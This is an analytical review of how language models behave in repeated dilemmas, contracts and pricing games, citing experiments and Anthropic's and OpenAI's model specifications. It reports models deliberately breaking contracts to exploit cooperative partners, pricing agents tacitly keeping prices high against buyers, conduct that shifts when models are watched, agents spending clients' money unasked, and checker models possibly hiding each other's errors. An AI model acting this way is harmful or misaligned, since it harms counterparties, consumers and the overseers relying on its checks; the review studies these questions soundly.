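A model that always defects in the last round is also predictable, and can lose even more because of it. In the standard ten-round game, it gets 32 points if its partner cooperates to the end. If the partner expects the defection and defects first, in round nine, the model gets 25 points and the partner gets 30. The model therefore loses 7 points by being predictable, compared with 3 for a model that cooperates in round ten.

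Models can also lose points by adjusting slowly when a partner starts to defect. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) had opponents switch strategy mid-game. When a cooperative opponent began to defect, the models at first kept cooperating. They took an average of 3.7 rounds to adjust to a switch, while ten human participants took 5.4. If a model let four defections pass unanswered, a partner could start defecting in round seven of a ten-round game and win by 38 points to 18. This evidence is weak because Singh and colleagues do not name the models and give conflicting accounts of their speed, saying in one place that they adapted at least as fast as people and in another that they adapted more slowly.

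### Contracts that models break

Language models have also exploited cooperative partners in simulated deals. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) has models act as customers and suppliers who agree on a contract and then decide whether to keep to it. In some games, the partner was a reference agent that cooperates but answers defection with defection. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made more profit than the reference agent did in the same role, but only by defecting often on a cooperative customer, in up to 42% of games. As customers, models earned at least as much as the reference agent, again by defecting often.

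The models still broke contracts often when the chance of being able to meet the terms rose from 55% to 95%, so difficulty was not the only cause. A preliminary analysis of their written reasoning, assisted by a language model, classed 93.6% of the customers' defections and 55.6% of the suppliers' as deliberate. Written reasoning is an uncertain guide to motives, but here the profits support the same conclusion.

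The same models were hard to exploit. Against a partner that defected immediately, they retaliated in at least 89.5% of the relevant games and complied while the partner was taking advantage of them in at most 22.2%. Claude Opus 5's supply-contract result doesn't contradict the last-round cooperation of earlier Claude models, because the model is newer and the task is different. But together the two results make it risky to assume that a model that is generous in a ten-round matrix game will be exploited in a commercial one.

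### Four kinds of protection

Rules that reward cooperation can lead a partner to cooperate whatever its character. *CoopEval* compares four ways to reward cooperation. It tests GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning, in a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and a traveler's dilemma. Every model received an instruction to maximize its own points.

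The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defects to 100% if everyone cooperates. The third column shows this share after a simulation in which higher-scoring models replace lower-scoring ones. The last column follows from how each protection works.

| Protection | Gain achieved | After selection | Can it work in a known last round? |
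|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% | No |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% | No |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | Not calculated | Only if the player has later partners |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners too | 23% | Not calculated | Only if the player has later partners |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% | Yes |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% | Yes |

Repetition worked because the last round wasn't announced. In the main experiments, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, which is enough to sustain cooperation in all four games. If the last round is announced, a partner can defect in it without risking retaliation, so repetition no longer protects a cooperative model in that round.

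Reputation can sustain cooperation in two players' last meeting if the one tempted to defect will later meet others who can see its record. But the models used these records poorly. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, and adding the records of earlier partners made the results worse.

A mediator is a third party that moves on behalf of the players who ask it to, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. With the standard payoffs, a player whose partner delegates gets 3 for delegating too, and at most 1 for refusing. If the partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects, which is also the player's best move. Delegating is therefore never worse than choosing a move oneself, and it requires neither trust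 nor a future round. The weaker models didn't always take advantage of this. GPT-4o achieved only 24% of the possible gain with mediation, while both versions of Gemini 3 Flash achieved more than 85%.

Contracts change the payoffs. If both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give them 3 points, the standard dilemma becomes the following game, where each cell shows the player's own points.

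| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Player defects | 2 | 1 |

Cooperating is now the better move whatever the partner does, even for a selfish player in a last round. *CoopEval* tests mediation and contracts in single-round games, where players cannot reward or punish each other later, so its results are directly relevant to a last round. It does not test adding them at the end of a longer game, where players might already have fallen out.

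Contracts produced the highest average but divided the gains unequally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning achieved 114% of the gain from universal cooperation. It could exceed 100% because contracts move points from one player to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 56%, though its results varied widely between games. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Its score rose to 80% after selection made the models that occasionally defected, mainly GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B, less common.

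Both protections require the partner's consent, which a partner who plans to defect can withhold. Under these rules, rejecting every contract and always defecting is still an equilibrium. This was seldom a problem in the experiment, because in most games at least one proposal was approved by every player. Contracts also need someone to collect the payments. In *CoopEval* the program transfers the points automatically, but the customers and suppliers in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* could agree to terms and then break them. A cooperative model making its last transaction with a stranger would be safer if a third party held a deposit than if it relied on a promise.

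## Whether models should cooperate in the last round

A deposit makes a last deal safe without relying on anyone's goodwill, but many deals have no deposit. Without one, a model that cooperates in the last round gives up a point or two. Whether it should cooperate depends on whose points they are and who else the deal affects.

### How a cooperative ending protects earlier rounds

The simplest argument for cooperating is that both players score higher if both cooperate in round ten than if both defect. But one model's cooperation does not cause the other's. A company gains a point or two by switching to a model that defects in round ten, whatever the other company's model does, so the companies face the same dilemma as their models.

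A better argument for cooperating in round ten is that it can give even a partner that cares only about its own points a reason to cooperate through round nine. If such a partner knows that the model will cooperate in round ten as long as nobody has defected by then, the partner earns 2 points more by waiting until round ten to defect than by defecting in round nine. That reason disappears if the partner knows that the model will defect in round ten.

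This works only if the model's cooperation is conditional, because a selfish partner has no reason to delay defecting if the model cooperates whatever happens.

The partner also has to know what the model will do in the last round, and can't learn this from the first nine. In Pal and colleagues' games, GPT-5 and the models that cooperated in the tenth round had all cooperated in the first nine, but GPT-5 defected in the tenth.

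### Being trustworthy and seeming so

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that people benefit from being trustworthy. According to McClennen's summary in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (2009), Gauthier claims that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme even when another choice would bring more utility. Gauthier calls people with this disposition constrained maximizers. They cooperate with those they believe to be like themselves and defect against everyone else, whereas straightforward maximizers defect whenever doing so gives them more utility.

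The problem is much older. In *Cooperative Capital Contractarianism*, Davis tests Gauthier's answer against two earlier challenges. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon asks why anyone would be just if injustice went unnoticed, and in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, a "fool" sees no reason to keep an agreement once breaking it benefits him.

Gauthier's answer depends on how well people can read each other. Suppose strangers meet for a single round with the standard payoffs, and a share *r* of them are constrained. Two constrained players recognize each other with probability *m*. A constrained player mistakes a straightforward one for a fellow cooperator with probability *e*, and is then exploited. In all other cases both players defect. The average payoffs are

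constrained: 1 + 2*rm* − (1 − *r*)*e*

straightforward: 1 + 4*re*

Being constrained pays more if

*m*/*e* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*)

Recognition has to be at least 2.5 times as likely as being fooled if half the population is constrained, and at least 6.5 times as likely if only a tenth is.

The main objection is that a player does even better by seeming constrained than by being constrained. In the formula, if straightforward players learn to imitate constrained ones perfectly, *m* equals *e*, the ratio is 1, and being constrained is never advantageous. Gauthier's argument therefore requires people's dispositions to be at least partly visible to others.

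Language models are easier to test than people, because anyone with access to a model can put it through ninety last rounds before signing a contract. But they can also be harder to predict, because the partner usually can't see the instructions the model has received. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, one sentence about maximizing points made three cooperative models defect almost every time. A model's published record is therefore weak evidence about a particular agent built on it, unless the partner can verify both the model and its instructions.

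A second objection to Gauthier is that even if adopting the disposition was wise, a person who reaches the last round can still gain by abandoning it. This objection is weaker for models, because a developer can train the disposition into a model before any deal begins. But competition between developers could still encourage defection. *CoopEval* criticizes training or prompting models to be prosocial because it works only if users and providers choose to do it, while pressure to score well in single-round dilemmas tends to favor defection.

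### Good behavior when nobody can punish

Some people will see a last-round defection as a warning. A model that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth seems to have behaved well only because its partner could retaliate. Human oversight of AI systems will sometimes lapse too, and a model whose good behavior depends on consequences can't be relied on during those lapses. Anthropic describes the character it wants its models to have in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is observing or testing it.

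But defecting in the last round doesn't show that a model would betray the people it works for. Although the partner can no longer retaliate, the researchers can still see the choice and retrain or replace the model. The rules also allow defection, and in these games it harms only the other player, who may be a program.

Testing the worry directly requires varying whether anyone can see the model's choice, as Perrault and Wilder did. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol became more generous when future partners would learn of its decisions. This is better evidence that a model's conduct depends on consequences than a last-round defection is, though the test involved being seen by partners, not by the people overseeing the model.

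### The client's money

When an agent negotiating for a company cooperates in round ten, it gives up some of the company's money. If the company has not agreed to this, the agent is being generous at the company's expense.

In Malenfant's experiments, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 often paid to help a partner. In their visible explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the partner from an unsafe choice. Many clients would approve of preventing harm, but some would want the agent to ask before spending their money on it.

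Defenders of cooperation can reply that clients rarely want to maximize profit by any means. A company may be angry with a buyer who cheats a supplier on the final order, because it expects its staff to keep their word. If the company authorized a promise, it has already agreed to the cost of keeping it. This reply is good when somebody made a promise, but nobody did in the ten-round games, and nine rounds of cooperation create an expectation, not a commitment. The objection about the client's money is therefore stronger in the laboratory than in most real contracts.

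Users may also prefer agents that win. But the last round contributes only a small part of the total payoff, and an agent can bargain hard over terms and still keep to them afterwards. Affonso reports that in games between models, the share they demanded in bargaining stayed between 32% and 51% and had little to do with how much they cooperated in the dilemma. The evidence is not entirely consistent, since Anthropic's models demanded less than OpenAI's newest ones in one of the paper's bargaining games.

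### The same payoffs in two deals

Suppose the standard payoffs are thousands of dollars, and the purchasing agents of two manufacturers have swapped surplus parts every month for nine months. The tenth swap is the last because one factory is closing. The contract fixes the number of parts but not their quality, and each agent must ship before seeing what the other has sent. An agent cooperates by sending good parts and defects by sending its worst stock.

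In the other deal, two agents set prices for the only two sellers of a product in a town. An agent cooperates by keeping its price high and defects by undercutting the other. The sellers have the same payoffs as the manufacturers, but here buyers pay more when the sellers cooperate.

How much buyers lose depends on the market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four sellers, in which the competitive price is 1.33 and the price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit is 2.05. The higher price raises the sellers' combined profit by 0.48. Buyers lose 0.66 in consumer surplus, the amount by which they value their purchases above the price, as calculated with the standard formula. They lose more than sellers gain partly because 24% of potential customers buy nothing at the higher price, compared with 2% at the competitive one. The table applies the same ratio of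 buyers' losses to sellers' gains to the two-seller town.

| | Two manufacturers, combined | Two sellers, combined | Buyers, compared with low prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 6 | −5.5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the parts swap, mutual cooperation creates $4,000 of value and nobody outside the deal loses anything. In the pricing deal, the sellers also gain $4,000, but the buyers lose about $5,500, so the town as a whole is worse off.

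The two deals also differ in whether the client's consent is enough to justify cooperating. If a manufacturer tells its agent to deal fairly to the end, the agent should send good parts, because the company bearing the cost has accepted it. If the manufacturer wants as much as the contract allows, sending good parts gives its money away. In the pricing deal, both sellers would gladly consent to high prices, but they can't consent for the buyers, who bear the cost and haven't been asked.

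A model's willingness to cooperate in the last round also supports cooperation in earlier rounds, which makes fair exchanges reliable but also makes cartels stable. If a purchasing agent will keep its word in the last swap, the earlier swaps are safe. If a pricing agent will hold its price in the last month, provided its rival has too, the rival no longer has a reason to cut prices the month before.

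This is a difficulty for cooperative AI, which aims to give AI agents the kind of cooperation that human societies depend on. *CoopEval* proves that under each of its protections, rational players can sustain any outcome that leaves all of them better off than an equilibrium of the original game. Only the players have to be better off, so a contract among sellers that fines anyone who cuts prices would qualify.

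### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Language models already restrain price competition in simulations without being told to. In Lee's experiment, each of the four sellers was a cheap language model with reasoning at its lowest setting, prompted to maximize long-run profit over an unknown number of rounds. The sellers could not communicate, but each saw everyone's prices for the last 20 rounds. A seller that dropped its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others held theirs would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, so each had an incentive to undercut.

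The table shows markets in which all four sellers used the same model. The middle column gives the share of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers achieved.

| Model | Share of the possible gain | Price pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | Well above competitive |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | Well above competitive |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | Moderately above competitive |
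| GPT-5 Nano | None | Above even the monopoly price |

Kindness probably doesn't explain Claude Haiku 4.5's result, because the same model defected essentially every time in Kundu and colleagues' single-round dilemma when told to maximize its own points. With many rounds ahead, a selfish player can earn more by keeping prices high, so training models to be less generous would not remove the problem. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperates in Affonso's games, yet its buyers faced the highest prices of all. It earned no collusive profit only because it priced so high that it lost customers.

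In mixed markets, Gemini set the highest prices, but its client gained less than the clients of the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which priced a few cents lower. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. An agent can thus hurt buyers by keeping prices high while its client's rivals take most of the gain.

What the models see also affects whether they cooperate. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where competition should push prices almost to cost. Agents that saw the full history of rival prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high when they played each other. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and periodically chose a range of prices with probabilities moved towards competitive prices.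 Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its meaning in competition law, but they warn that auditing only the model and its prompt could miss the cause of high prices.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment by Fish and others, agents reached high prices without being told to collude, and small changes in the prompt had large effects. When the researchers inserted worries about a price war into an agent's reasoning, its prices rose, so such worries seem to have contributed to the high prices.

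It is unclear whether simply prohibiting collusion reduces it. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that telling agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, weakened it in most conditions. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and others in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not. The sellers in that experiment chose quantities instead of prices, which may explain the difference.

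None of this evidence involves an announced last round. If pricing agents knew which period was the last, a selfish agent should cut its price in that period, while a reciprocator might keep its price high. Last-round cooperation would then make buyers pay high prices for one more period, and would also make high prices easier to sustain in earlier periods.

### Models that check other models

A similar problem arises when one model repeatedly checks another's work. If the checker lets an error pass and the other model later returns the favor, both benefit by their own measure, but the people relying on the checks are worse off. A model that cooperates readily with other models might fall into this arrangement, and one that cooperates to the end would continue it even in the last round, when no favor can be returned.

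However, sacrificing one's own interests to help a partner is different from sacrificing a supervisor's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its own points in the last round, and no third party lost anything. Selfish models could also cover for each other for as long as they benefited from it. The experiments on last-round cooperation therefore provide little evidence about whether cooperative models are more likely to collude against people.

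Researchers could get better evidence by adding a bystander who loses 6 points whenever both players cooperate. The two players together gain 4 points from mutual cooperation, so the three would lose a combined 2 points. A model that cares about everyone affected should stop cooperating, while a model loyal to its partner would continue.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic discusses a case similar to the parts swap, in which Claude negotiates for one person with an AI agent that represents another. It wants Claude to be "honest and considerate" towards the other party, but not to represent that party's interests. Claude should be courteous to agents that are courteous, and may be suspicious of those that act adversarially. This resembles reciprocity in manners, but Anthropic does not ask Claude to give up a client's money to repay the other agent's past generosity.

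Defecting in the last round is harder to justify when the agent has promised to cooperate. Claude's constitution says that Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone, and an agent that promises good parts while planning to send bad ones would be deceiving its partner. The constitution adds that Claude talks to so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", where one dishonest act can damage later trust. A model with millions of users will usually keep dealing with other people after its last round with one partner.

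The same document applies to the pricing deal less directly. In judging a harm, Claude should weigh, among other factors, how many people it affects and whether they consented, and both count against high prices. Askell and Carlsmith also mention an employee who refuses to break antitrust law, but as a comparison for refusing to help people seize power illegitimately. Anthropic's position on supervision is explicit. It does not want Claude to collude in unsafe behavior with other AIs, including copies of itself.

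Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the assistant "may only pursue goals entailed by applicable instructions" and OpenAI's own rules. It should not act directly to benefit humanity unless someone explicitly tells it to. It can use other people's preferences to interpret an instruction, but not as goals in themselves. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if models obeyed only the instructions OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

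On this view, a model told to maximize points should defect in round ten. If the client has given no goal, the answer is less obvious, because OpenAI also wants the assistant to assume, without evidence otherwise, that users weakly prefer kindness. A model could reasonably read that as permission to cooperate in the last round of a friendly exchange.

OpenAI's highest-level rules are meant to keep models from breaking the law, but those rules may not protect the buyers in the pricing deal. As Lee notes, antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and pricing agents can keep prices high without communicating. OpenAI also asks models to limit disruption to people other than the user, though its examples of side effects are actions like sending emails and deleting files, not raising prices.

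These two documents may not explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated and GPT-5.2 defected, since both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. OpenAI's models also differ from one another. GPT-5.1 passed at the last move of the centipede game, while GPT-5.4 took the larger share well before it. Anthropic's document also doesn't settle what Claude should do when it faces a copy of itself. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* that the constitution doesn't explicitly discuss functional decision theory, which bears on that case.

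### Three possible aims

A developer could train a model to always cooperate, to reciprocate, or to follow its client's instructions within limits that protect other people. The table shows the consequences of each aim.

| Situation | Always cooperate | Reciprocate | Follow the client within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last swap, client wants to deal fairly | Sends good parts | Sends good parts if the partner has | Sends good parts |
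| Last swap, client wants all the contract allows | Sends good parts anyway | Sends good parts anyway if the partner has | Sends the worst parts the contract allows |
| Partner sent bad parts last month | Sends good parts | Sends bad parts | Depends on the instructions |
| Rival seller keeps its price high | Keeps its price high | Keeps its price high | Competes, if the limits cover prices |
| Another model asks it to hide an error | May hide it | May hide it to return a favor | Reports it |

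Always cooperating is the easiest policy to reject because it gives partners no reason to cooperate and spends the client's money on people who cheat the client. Reciprocity corrects both faults but leaves out everyone except the two players, so it works badly in the pricing and supervision cases.

Following the client within limits gives the best answers in the table if the limits are right. "Obey the law" is too weak a limit for pricing agents. A stricter limit would require them to set each price as if the current round were the last, ignoring how rivals might respond later. If all sellers in Lee's market did this, they would end up at the competitive price of 1.33. Clients who want high prices would object, but their objection has little weight when other people pay those prices.

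If a client has said nothing about the last round, reciprocity is a sensible default as long as it harms no outsider, because most people would probably want an agent acting for them to finish a fair exchange fairly. The default should also depend on how much the client would lose. OpenAI already wants an agent and its user to agree on a maximum cost before the agent acts on its own, and a similar limit could apply to how much an agent gives up by cooperating. With a limit of 2 points, a model could cooperate in round ten of the standard game after nine cooperative rounds. If the last round were worth ten times as much, cooperating with a cooperative partner would mean giving up 20 points, and the model should ask its client first.
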